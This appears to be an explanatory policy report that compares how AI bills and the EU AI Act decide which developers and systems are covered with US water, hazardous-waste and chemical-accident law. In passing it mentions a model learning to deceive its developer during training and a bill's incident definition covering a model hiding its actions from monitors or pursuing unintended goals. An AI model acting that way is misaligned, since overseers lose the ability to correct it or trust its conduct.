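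Supporters of use-based coverage argue that most harm depends on the setting. A chatbot's mistakes in a birthday poem hurt nobody, but the same chatbot may do real damage if an employer lets it reject job applicants. The employer knows what the job requires and can check the decisions. A law that lists uses also covers small and old-fashioned systems that would fall below any compute or spending threshold.

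But such laws can affect far more people than a law on frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that make decisions materially affecting access to jobs or services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm "decides" who sees the advert. This is partly a drafting problem. The EU, for example, exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, even if they work in a listed area, unless they profile people.

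A more basic problem is that some hazards don't belong to any listed use. Annex III doesn't list helping a stranger make a nerve agent, and adding it would achieve little. The list depends on the purpose a provider intends, and no provider would declare that purpose, just as the stranger would not file an impact assessment. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the existing eight areas. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a model learning to deceive its developer, may arise during training. A hospital or bank that later bought the model might be harmed by the deception and would have little chance of detecting it.

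A list of uses therefore works well against discrimination in hiring but poorly against help with weapons. The EU relies on its separate rules for general-purpose models to address help with weapons.

### A federal line between development and use

In Congress, the distinction between development and use has become a way to divide power between Washington and the states. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It was a discussion draft that the sponsors had not formally introduced (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

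Section 121 of the draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law pre-emption. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, states could still regulate how companies deploy, distribute and offer models, and how people use them after deployment. Common-law claims and laws that apply to everyone would also survive.

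The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would displace a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data. Under the draft, California probably could not require monitoring during training and evaluation, as OpenAI suggested, because that would regulate development. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion would have a better chance of surviving because it relies on nuisance and unfair competition law.

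Suppose instead that a state banned companies from offering any model that gives expert help with chemical weapons. The draft lets states regulate the offering of models, but a developer might be able to comply with the ban only by changing how it trains. A court would have to decide whether to treat the ban as a rule about offering models or about training them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

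Still, there is a sensible case for regulating development federally. A company trains a model once and sells it in fifty states, so conflicting state rules on training are harder to satisfy than conflicting rules on lending, which banks already follow state by state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It claims pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association favours a similar division, with the federal government responsible for national and international risks and states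 free to govern AI in areas they already oversee.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which grew out of the same framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and a licensed outside organisation must assess it. The company that spends $900 million a year would pass the $1 billion spending threshold because the bill counts three years together. But the laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing would not count as large, so it would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor.

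The bill's definitions of harm would fill several gaps in the state laws. Loss of control and the theft of a frontier model's weights both count as critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt. The July intrusion might have qualified, although the definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means. Catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, which could cover an attack on hospitals that a model carries out under a criminal gang's close direction.

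The bill's trigger is less adaptable than its duties. The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires officials to set each threshold to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If distillation made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, officials could not lower the compute threshold to cover their developers without a new act of Congress.

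### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a different bill on the same day (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop a powerful AI system and cut off its users. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

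The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computation to develop. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have trained the system, so the bill could cover a cloud company that earns enough from somebody else's open-weight model. But a model launched this year had no revenue last year, so its operator might not be covered until the following January unless officials treat the model as part of an older product.

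The compute test uses prevailing cloud prices. Suppose a system took 60 million chip-hours to develop. At $2 an hour, the cost is $120 million and the bill covers the system. If officials later applied a price of $1.50, the cost would be $90 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The bill does require the department to update both definitions every year, taking into account capabilities and how developers share weights.

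The bill's definition of an incident includes a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal nobody intended, and it sets no minimum harm for either. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage also counts. But the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI would surely have cited that exclusion in July. The bill would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model anyway, because the company was not offering it to anyone.

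The following hypothetical cases show how differently these triggers work. They assume that no other fact brings the company within the rule.

| Case | Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory spends $3 billion a year, trains a model above 10^26 operations and sells nothing | Covered | Covered, but not as a large developer | Not covered | Not covered |
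| A cloud company trains nothing and earned $600 million last year from another developer's open-weight model, which cost $150 million in computation | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A firm sells a small program that ranks job applicants in Berlin | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, from December 2027 |
| A start-up spends $40 million distilling a general model that can help design a pathogen | Not covered | Not covered, if training stays below 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

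### What states could still do

No trigger in the table covers the start-up, so it matters whether a state law could cover it. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's article on EPIC. States could still apply their general laws, regulate deployers and users, and protect minors. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes this as matching pre-emption to the functions that the federal law takes over. The match would be poor if courts read "developers" to include companies below the federal threshold, because the start-up would have no federal duty to report an incident and its state could not create one.

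The AI Kill Switch Act contains no general bar on state AI laws. It would override only state open-records laws, and only for confidential information that companies give the department.

Trahan has since changed her approach to pre-emption. On 19 November she published an outline under which the federal law would set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

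As of 2 December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. Both bills introduced in July will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Trahan's version has better prospects in the next Congress because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But she had not released its full text by the end of November, and a floor protects a state law only if someone decides that the law is "more protective". That would be difficult to decide for a state law that covered more developers but required less of each.

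## Pollution and waste law

None of the federal AI bills has become law, so nobody knows how well their triggers would work. The United States has half a century of experience with a similar choice in water law. To clean up rivers, Congress passed a law in 1972 that mostly regulates what comes out of pipes. The hazardous waste rules of 1980 use two triggers, one based on where a waste came from and the other on how it behaves in laboratory tests.

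### Permits for pipes

The Clean Water Act bans discharging a pollutant without a permit, but its definitions make the ban much narrower than hazard-based coverage. The Environmental Protection Agency's page *Clean Water Act Section 502* defines a discharge as adding a pollutant to navigable waters "from any point source". A point source is a "discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe, ditch, well or large animal feedlot. The list of pollutants is broad and includes sewage, heat, sand and agricultural waste. Manure is therefore a pollutant whether it reaches a river through a factory's pipe or washes off a field in the rain, but only the factory needs a permit.

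Congress explicitly excluded irrigation return flows in 1977 and agricultural stormwater in 1987. The exclusion can apply even if the water comes out of a pipe. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, gives the example of tile drains, which are perforated pipes that many farmers bury under their fields. Lawyers still dispute the exclusion's limits. *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance v. Nickels* (2026), a petition to the Supreme Court, concerns whether it also covers pollution from non-farm land that mixes with irrigation water on its way to a river.

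It made sense to start with pipes because their pollution is easier to trace. Before 1972, governments regulated water pollution largely by setting standards for the water itself, so an official who found a dirty river had to trace the pollution back to its source. The Congressional Research Service's *The Clean Water Act at Fifty* describes a widespread view at the time that this approach was flawed and that enforcement took too long. A pipe has an owner, and an inspector can take a sample where it ends, whereas rain that runs off 400 farms is much harder to assign to anyone.

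But that runoff turned out to be most of the remaining problem. EPA's *National Nonpoint Source Program* (2016) reports that nonpoint sources, meaning everything that is not a point source, pollute 85% of rivers and streams and 80% of lakes and reservoirs. The percentages cover only waters that states had assessed and for which they had identified a possible source of the damage. They count polluted waters rather than amounts of pollution, and a river in the 85% may also have a polluting factory on its bank. Nonpoint sources include city streets, failing septic tanks and abandoned mines as well as farms, but states named agriculture as the leading source of damage to the rivers and lakes they surveyed. More than 614,000 miles of river, about 55% of the length assessed, failed to meet state goals.

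The figures are also a decade old. EPA's *Nonpoint Source Program and Grants Guidelines for States and Territories* (2024) repeats them from the 2016 report and still calls nonpoint pollution the country's leading cause of impaired water.

### Moving the pipe back

Because the permit requirement depends on a pipe, a polluter might try to avoid it by ending the pipe short of the water. The County of Maui in Hawaii pumped about 4 million gallons of partly treated sewage a day into four wells, and the sewage travelled about half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific. The county had no permit, and environmental groups sued in 2012. A well is a point source and the ocean is a navigable water, so the dispute was whether the sewage had reached the ocean "from" the wells.

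In *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected both sides' readings of the permit requirement. The county argued that it needed a permit only if a point source itself delivered the pollutant to the ocean. The Court objected that the owner of a pipe on the shore could then escape the law by moving the pipe back a few yards. The environmental groups defended the appeals court's test, which required a permit if the pollutant was "fairly traceable" to a point source. Because scientists can now trace pollutants a very long way, the Court thought this test would require permits in bizarre cases, such as for pollutants that arrive on a bird's feathers or take 100 years to travel through 250 miles of groundwater.

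The Court instead voted six to three to require a permit for a direct discharge or its "functional equivalent", according to SCOTUSblog's *County of Maui, Hawaii v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020). How long and how far the pollutant travels will usually matter most. Judges may also consider what it travels through, how much it is diluted or chemically changed, how much of it arrives, how it enters the water and whether it is still recognisably the same pollution. An owner needs a permit if the pipe ends a few feet from the sea, but probably not if it ends 50 miles away and the pollutants arrive many years later, mixed with much other material. The Court admitted that its test does not settle the cases in between.

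Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the test "has no clear meaning". The county and the federal government also warned that it might require permits for 650,000 similar wells and more than 20 million household septic systems. The majority replied that EPA had required permits for some discharges through groundwater for over 30 years without any unmanageable expansion, and that judges could reduce the penalty for an owner who had reasonably thought no permit was necessary. This reply addresses unfairness to owners better than it addresses delay. The federal district court in Hawaii had ruled against the county in 2014, but it then had to apply the new test to the same wells and did not rule against the county again until 2021, nine years after the groups sued.

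Courts often hesitate to extend a rule, as Schauer's example of bears and pigs suggests, but here the act's wording helped. It covers any addition "from" a point source, and Congress did not write "directly from". Narrower wording could have left the loophole open until Congress closed it. The ruling still requires the pollution to begin at a point source, so rain running off a field is not the functional equivalent of a discharge from a pipe, even if it does as much damage.

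### Limits based on the river's condition

The Clean Water Act has a backstop that does start from the harm. Each state sets quality standards for its waters and lists the waters that fail them. For each pollutant responsible, the state calculates a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most the water can receive and still meet the standard. It divides this amount among point sources, nonpoint sources and a margin of safety.

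Suppose a river can take 100 kg of phosphorus a day but receives 160 kg, 40 kg from a sewage plant and 120 kg from farms. The state allows the plant 20 kg and the farms 70 kg, and keeps 10 kg as a margin. The plant's share goes into its permit, so the plant has to comply. If the farms change nothing, the river still receives 140 kg. Even closing the plant would leave 120 kg, which is more than the river can take.

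There is no federal permit that could set the farms' share. The court in *City of Arcadia v. U.S. Environ. Protection Agency* explained that officials can enforce reductions against nonpoint polluters only to the extent that a state makes those reductions requirements under its own law. Some states have done this. The *County of Maui* opinion mentions California's rules on logging and vineyards, but also an Oklahoma programme that only encourages farmers to plough less.

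The backstop applies widely but has little force. California's Garcia River is polluted only by nonpoint sources, such as sediment from logging, and landowners argued that the federal requirement to calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL) therefore did not apply to it. The Ninth Circuit's *Pronsolino v. Nastri* (2002) held that it did. But a TMDL is only a calculation, and the Justice Department's brief, *Pronsolino v. Nastri*, calls TMDLs "informational tools". States have a duty to produce TMDLs but mostly ignored it for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* describes the programme as dormant until lawsuits forced states and EPA to act.

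Congress's audit office, GAO, later compared progress on point sources, which need permits, with progress on nonpoint sources, which don't. For *Clean Water Act* (2013), its auditors asked state officials about a representative sample of 191 TMDLs that were more than five years old. The officials reported that 83% had met their targets for point sources and 20% had met their targets for nonpoint sources. These figures are the officials' own judgments, and the lack of permits may not explain the whole gap, because runoff is also physically harder to control than discharge from a pipe. But the officials also reported that landowner participation and adequate funding, which they thought were among the most helpful factors, were absent in at least two-thirds of cases. EPA cannot order landowners to control runoff. It estimated that, at past rates of funding and progress, restoring the waters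 damaged by nonpoint pollution would take more than 1,000 years.

EPA can offer states money, and since 1987 it has given them grants under section 319 of the act. For each federal dollar spent on projects, other partners have contributed about eight. By 2024 EPA had recorded improvements in 12,300 miles of rivers and streams, equal to about 2% of the length that states had reported as impaired in 2016. The grants also depend on each year's budget. The President's proposal for 2026 would have cut the programme from about $174 million to nothing, according to a chart by ECOS (2025), an association of state environmental agencies.

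Chesapeake Bay, on the Atlantic coast, is perhaps the best test of the backstop, because governments there have worked towards a TMDL with a 2025 deadline. As the deadline approached, the US Geological Survey's *The nonpoint source challenge* (2025) found that the water still fell short of its goals, mainly because of nonpoint pollution. The Congressional Research Service's *Chesapeake Bay Restoration* describes this pollution as "generally unregulated" and lists as one obstacle that the measures against it are voluntary. Officials now plan to keep evaluating progress until 2040.

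In 2025 the Supreme Court weakened the link to water quality even for sources that need a permit. San Francisco's permit for a sewage plant made the city's compliance depend partly on whether the water receiving the discharge met quality standards, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Says EPA Has No Authority to Impose “End-Result” Requirements* (2025). The Court held 5–4 that EPA may not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into, as SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) reports. EPA can still work out what a plant must do to protect the water and require it in the permit. This is fairer to the plant, which can't control what its neighbours discharge, but officials must identify each necessary measure in advance.

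### Waste with two triggers

American hazardous waste law uses more than one trigger. A waste is hazardous if it appears on a list or has any of four dangerous characteristics. EPA first issued these federal rules (40 CFR Part 261) in 1980 under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act.

Lists in chemical accident law name dangerous substances, but many entries on the waste lists name an industrial process. One covers the sludge left when a factory treats wastewater from electroplating, which uses an electric current to coat objects with metal. Another covers certain solvents that have been used to remove grease. With a few stated exceptions, electroplating sludge counts as hazardous because of how it was produced, so the factory doesn't have to test it. Discarded chemical products, such as certain pesticides, have their own lists.

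The four characteristics cover everything else:

| Characteristic | What makes a waste hazardous |
|---|---|
| Ignitable | A liquid with a flash point below 60 °C, apart from some watery alcohol solutions; also certain solids, compressed gases and oxidisers |
| Corrosive | A watery waste with a pH of 2 or less, or of 12.5 or more; or a liquid that corrodes steel by more than 6.35 mm a year at 55 °C |
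| Reactive | A waste that can explode, reacts violently with water or gives off dangerous fumes; the rule relies on description more than on numbers |
| Toxic | A waste whose leachate contains any of 40 contaminants at or above a set level, such as 5.0 mg per litre for lead, 1.0 for cadmium, 0.5 for benzene or 0.2 for mercury |

The toxicity test simulates leachate, the liquid that seeps out of waste in a landfill. A laboratory tumbles the waste for about 18 hours in a mildly acidic fluid weighing 20 times as much as the solid, then measures what has dissolved.

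A contractor who blasts old lead paint off a steel bridge has a heap of used grit to throw away. No list of hazardous wastes mentions it. A laboratory puts 100 g of the grit into 2 litres of fluid, and 14 mg of lead dissolves. That is 7 mg per litre, above the limit of 5.0, so the grit is hazardous waste. The contractor can skip the test if each kilogram of grit contains less than 100 mg of lead, because the test uses 20 litres of fluid per kilogram and the result would be below 5 mg per litre even if all the lead dissolved.

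Lists and tests each cover some waste that the other misses. EPA listed electroplating sludge partly because it contains nickel, for which the toxicity test has no limit. Regulators can't list every heap of grit in advance, but a test can still cover it. Both can miss the same waste, however. The corrosivity test applies only to liquids, so it doesn't cover dry lye crystals, although they burn damp skin.

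### Diluted and processed waste

A company could try to escape a hazardous waste listing by changing the waste. It might stir a drum of electroplating sludge into a truckload of harmless dirt, or burn the sludge and argue that ash is not sludge. EPA wrote two rules in 1980 to prevent this. Under the mixture rule, any waste that contains listed hazardous waste is itself hazardous. Under the derived-from rule, anything left over from treating, storing or disposing of a hazardous waste is also hazardous, including ash, sludge and leachate.

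A factory that mixes 200 kg of electroplating sludge into 9,800 kg of ordinary rubbish therefore has 10,000 kg of hazardous waste, even if the mixture passes all four tests. The rule is less strict for waste that was hazardous only because it failed a test. If the contractor cleans the bridge grit until it passes, the grit is no longer hazardous waste, though separate landfill rules forbid diluting it as a substitute for proper treatment.

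A comparable rule for AI would cover a model distilled from a covered model until its developer showed that the dangerous capability had not carried over.

Industry complained that the two rules covered far too much. Ash that retained barely a trace of the original danger could remain hazardous waste indefinitely, at considerable expense. In *Shell Oil Co. v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down both rules because EPA had not given the public proper notice of them, not because they were too broad. EPA temporarily reinstated them a few months later. In 1995 it proposed exempting low-risk waste once its contaminants fell below set concentrations, but it never adopted a general version of the exemption.

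The final rules of 2001 made a smaller concession. If EPA had listed a waste only for being ignitable, corrosive or reactive, the waste and its residues can leave the system once they have none of the four characteristics. The same appeals court upheld the main rules in *American Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2003). A company can also ask EPA to "delist" the waste from a particular site by showing that it isn't dangerous. The burden of proof is on the company, so the waste stays in the system unless the company meets it. That seems right for a substance that can poison a town's groundwater, although it is hard on a small firm with a few drums of harmless ash.

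### Exemptions by origin

Some waste is exempt from both triggers because of who produced it. Part 261 exempts household waste, so a family that throws out liquid drain cleaner with a pH of 13.5 isn't handling hazardous waste, but a factory that discards the same bottle may be. The exemption exists because inspectors can't visit every home.

Other exemptions have more to do with industry's interests. The rules exclude waste from drilling for oil and gas, most waste from mining and processing ores, and ash from burning coal. Water that comes up with oil can contain more benzene than the toxicity limit and still not count as hazardous waste. Congress ordered most of these exclusions in 1980, initially while EPA studied the wastes, which come in enormous volumes and would be expensive to manage as hazardous. Other laws may apply, and EPA has had separate, lighter rules for power-station coal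 ash since 2015. But like the Clean Water Act's exclusion of farm runoff, these exemptions apply however hazardous the waste is, so testing it can't bring it under the rules.

### The European combined approach

The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, requires member states to combine limits on pollution sources with quality standards for the water. Article 10 calls this the combined approach. Authorities first control each source. Controls on an industrial plant may follow the best available techniques or cap its emissions. Controls on diffuse pollution, which Americans call nonpoint pollution, include good environmental practice where appropriate. If the water would still miss its quality standard, the authorities must set stricter controls.

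For the river that can take 100 kg of phosphorus, the authorities might begin by requiring the sewage plant to cut its discharge to 20 kg, which good equipment can achieve. The river would still receive 140 kg, and restricting the plant further could not bring that down to 100 kg. Article 11 also requires measures against diffuse pollution, which may include bans, permits or registration under binding rules. The directive therefore requires authorities to act on the farms' share, while the Clean Water Act leaves that choice to each state.

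The standard for the water can also block a new project. In 2015, in a case about deepening the river Weser in Germany, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities must refuse permission for a project that would worsen the status of a body of water, unless an exception applies.

Results have still been poor. The directive's original deadline for good water status was 2015, with extensions possible until 2027. In 2024, the European Environment Agency reported that only 37% of surface waters had reached good ecological status or better. The agency named agriculture as the most significant pressure. The directive binds governments, so farmers have no rules to follow under it until a national authority writes them, and many authorities have used the extensions instead.

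## Chemical accident law

EPA's runoff figures count polluted rivers, so they give only a rough idea of what the Clean Water Act's permit requirement leaves out. In 2002 a federal agency measured the gaps in chemical accident law more directly, by reviewing two decades of fires, explosions and gas releases and checking whether the chemicals involved were on the government's lists.

### Lists and quantities

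In December 1984 a gas release in Bhopal, India, quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. In 1990, after several serious accidents in the United States, Congress required two sets of rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. In 1996 EPA issued the Risk Management Program rule, which is meant to protect the public and the environment.

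Both rules depend mainly on a list of chemicals, each with a threshold quantity. OSHA's standard applies to a site if one of its processes contains a listed chemical at or above the threshold, or if it keeps at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquids or gases in one place. EPA's rule applies to a process with more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance. A process can be as simple as a storage tank. For chlorine, OSHA's threshold is 1,500 pounds and EPA's is 2,500, so a company with 2,000 pounds in a tank must follow OSHA's standard but not EPA's.

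EPA's rule applies to more than 11,700 facilities, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA reinforces the Risk Management Program to bolster protections against chemical accidents*. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains that a facility has minimal duties for a process that has had no accident with off-site consequences in five years and whose worst-case release would not reach places such as schools or hospitals. So EPA considers the actual danger when setting duties, but only at sites that already meet the list-and-quantity test.

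The great advantage of a list is that it's easy to use. An owner can look up the chemical, check how much is in the tank and know the same day whether the law applies.

### Accidents with unlisted chemicals

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules. Its *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined accidents in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Investigators searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports, for cases between January 1980 and June 2001 that caused serious harm. They left out accidents in transport, laboratories, mining and explosives manufacturing. They found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

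They then compared the chemicals with both agencies' rules as they stood at the time of the study, even for accidents that happened before those rules existed.

| | OSHA's standard | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals covered | 30% of incidents | 20% |
| Chemicals not covered | 50% | 60% |
| Not enough information | 20% | 20% |

Slightly more than half of the incidents involved chemicals that neither agency's rules covered. More than 90% involved hazards already described in published literature, so a lack of scientific knowledge was seldom the problem.

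The lists missed so much partly because of how the agencies built them. OSHA took its reactive chemicals from a 1975 publication of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which rated 325 chemicals for instability on a scale from 0 to 4. OSHA listed the 38 that scored 3 or 4. But the ratings, which NFPA designed for emergency crews, describe how a substance behaves alone or with water. Only about 10% of the 167 incidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4. EPA listed no chemicals for their reactivity, because it found "insufficient technical information" to write criteria.

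In many accidents the danger came from a combination of chemicals. In 1999 a night-shift supervisor at a leather factory in Whitehall, Michigan, mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for the chemical he usually received, and directed the driver to a tank of ferrous sulfate. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. NFPA had rated neither chemical. Incompatible chemicals caused 36% of the incidents, and CSB concluded that lists of individual chemicals could not adequately cover such combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's two AI models, which are alarming only in combination, pose the same problem for AI law.

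The 50% figure comes from data that CSB describes as a sample from which nobody can calculate accident rates or trends. Investigators usually knew which chemical was involved but not how much of it, so some "covered" chemicals may have been below the threshold. Some "uncovered" ones may have been in a process that the rules covered because of another chemical. Coverage also doesn't guarantee safety. Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list when it exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in 1999 and killed five people. The study therefore measures how much the lists left out, not how many deaths a better list would have prevented.

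### The response to the study

CSB recommended that OSHA extend its standard to dangerous combinations of chemicals and process conditions, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction releases. It asked EPA to do the same for accidents that could seriously affect the public. New Jersey was already considering a similar rule, which would have covered a process if its reaction released 100 calories per gram and there was enough material to send a pressure wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch as far as 100 metres. CSB also described a more flexible option in which experts evaluate a process and the law applies if they find it could cause a catastrophe. This option would cover more of the danger, but both the company and the regulator would need the expertise to evaluate the process.

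Industry had objected to a broader standard before the study began. In 1995 five workers died at Napp Technologies in New Jersey after water got into a blender containing two chemicals that weren't on OSHA's list. Six labour unions asked OSHA for an emergency revision. Two trade associations replied in 1996 that the changes would greatly increase costs, particularly for small businesses, without substantial benefits. OSHA put the issue on its 2001 agenda but withdrew it that December. The unions' main proposal would not have solved the problem. Even if OSHA had listed every chemical that NFPA rated from 1 to 4, the list would have covered fewer than half of the 167 incidents.

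The study did not change either agency's list. EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* reports that in 2003 CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, cited six more recent reactive incidents, none in a process that the safety rules covered. OSHA did carry out a smaller recommendation, to collect data on reactive incidents. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* reports that OSHA declined it in 2003, began collecting the data in 2014 and satisfied CSB in 2021. OSHA was then still evaluating how its standard should address reactive hazards, 19 years after the study.

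### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and distributed farm supplies in West, Texas. The fire heated the company's ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, and about 30 tons of it exploded, according to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board wraps up investigation into 2013 West Fertilizer blast*. The fire and explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, according to CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The blast injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site.

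The company was already subject to EPA's Risk Management Program because it had tanks of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas on EPA's list. Ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded, was not on the list, so the program required the company to plan for an accident with the ammonia but not with the ammonium nitrate. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* quotes a trade group's statement that the ammonia tanks withstood the blast.

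Ammonium nitrate was not on OSHA's Process Safety Management list either. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but shelved the idea in 2001, according to CSB's *West Preliminary Findings*. A separate OSHA standard on explosives covered the storage of ammonium nitrate, but it allowed combustible wooden bins if the wood had been treated to stop it absorbing the chemical. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016) reports that CSB also found that many agencies with a role in safeguarding ammonium nitrate knew little or nothing about this standard. Better coverage alone would not have corrected the rule on wooden bins or made agencies aware of the standard.

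American law does use hazard categories for one lighter duty. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, companies report their stocks of hazardous chemicals so that local emergency services can prepare. The act uses OSHA's definition of a hazardous chemical, which is based on categories of health and physical hazard, according to National Law Review's *EPA Conforms EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2026). That definition covers ammonium nitrate, but the act exempts fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023) describes "significant confusion" about the exemption.

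CSB concluded that a "patchwork" of standards and guidance governed ammonium nitrate storage, as quoted in The Synergist's *CSB* (2016). It recommended that EPA add the chemical to its programme, and that OSHA either list it or strengthen the explosives standard. It also wanted existing sites to replace their wooden bins gradually, according to CSB's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report*. Truthout's *Even After 2013 Texas Fertilizer Explosion, Hundreds of Communities Still at Risk* cites CSB figures showing that more than 1,300 facilities across the United States stored fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate.

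The Agricultural Retailers Association (ARA) opposed listing ammonium nitrate. In Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*, it argued that ammonium nitrate is a dry solid that creates no "air release hazard", the main concern of EPA's programme, and that OSHA's process standard was meant for manufacturers. It preferred to update the existing storage rule. This position has some merit, because a short rule on bins and sprinklers might improve safety at a small depot more than a 14-part management programme would. ARA also estimated that applying the process standard to fertiliser retailers would cost more than $100 million.

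### Four revisions and the same gap

Ammonium nitrate is still on neither agency's list. EPA left it out of its 2017 amendments and told CSB that it planned no immediate action, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. In February 2023, EPA said it would consider the chemical in a future rule. The 2024 rule added duties for sites already in the programme, but safety advocates quoted in Oil & Gas Watch's *A new EPA rule is meant to prevent chemical disasters* complained that it left out ammonium nitrate.

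In February 2026 EPA proposed to remove many of the 2024 duties, including most of the required studies of safer technology. It estimates this would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. EPA took comments until 11 May, and on 7 August Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Unless EPA changes them first, the 2024 rule's main duties are due to start in May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

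The 2026 proposal is the fourth proposed revision in ten years, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). Successive administrations have added, removed, restored and again tried to remove duties for covered sites. None of the completed revisions extended the rules to ammonium nitrate. The 2026 proposal does not address accidental releases of unlisted substances, according to its entry in the federal regulatory agenda published by the White House budget office (OMB).

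A list also affects which accidents officials count when they judge whether it works. EPA supports its 2026 proposal by citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. Those figures would not normally include an ammonium nitrate explosion, because companies report accidents involving the listed substances. CSB found that companies had reported only 25% of the reactive incidents from June 1994 to June 1999 to EPA under the programme. Reported accidents could therefore fall while uncovered ones continued.

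### The general duty clause

The Clean Air Act's accident provisions extend beyond the substances on EPA's list. Since 1990, section 112(r)(1) has imposed a general duty on owners and operators of fixed sites that produce, process, handle or store any quantity of a listed substance or any other "extremely hazardous substance". They must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences if a release happens.

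A Senate report on the 1990 law states that a substance can be extremely hazardous without being on any list, if brief exposure after a release to the air could cause death, injury or property damage because of the substance's toxicity, reactivity, flammability or similar properties. Coverage under this test depends almost entirely on the hazard. The test probably covered West Fertilizer's ammonium nitrate, though a lawyer could argue, as ARA did, that a solid fertiliser poses no air-release hazard. EPA could answer that the Senate report mentions reactivity.

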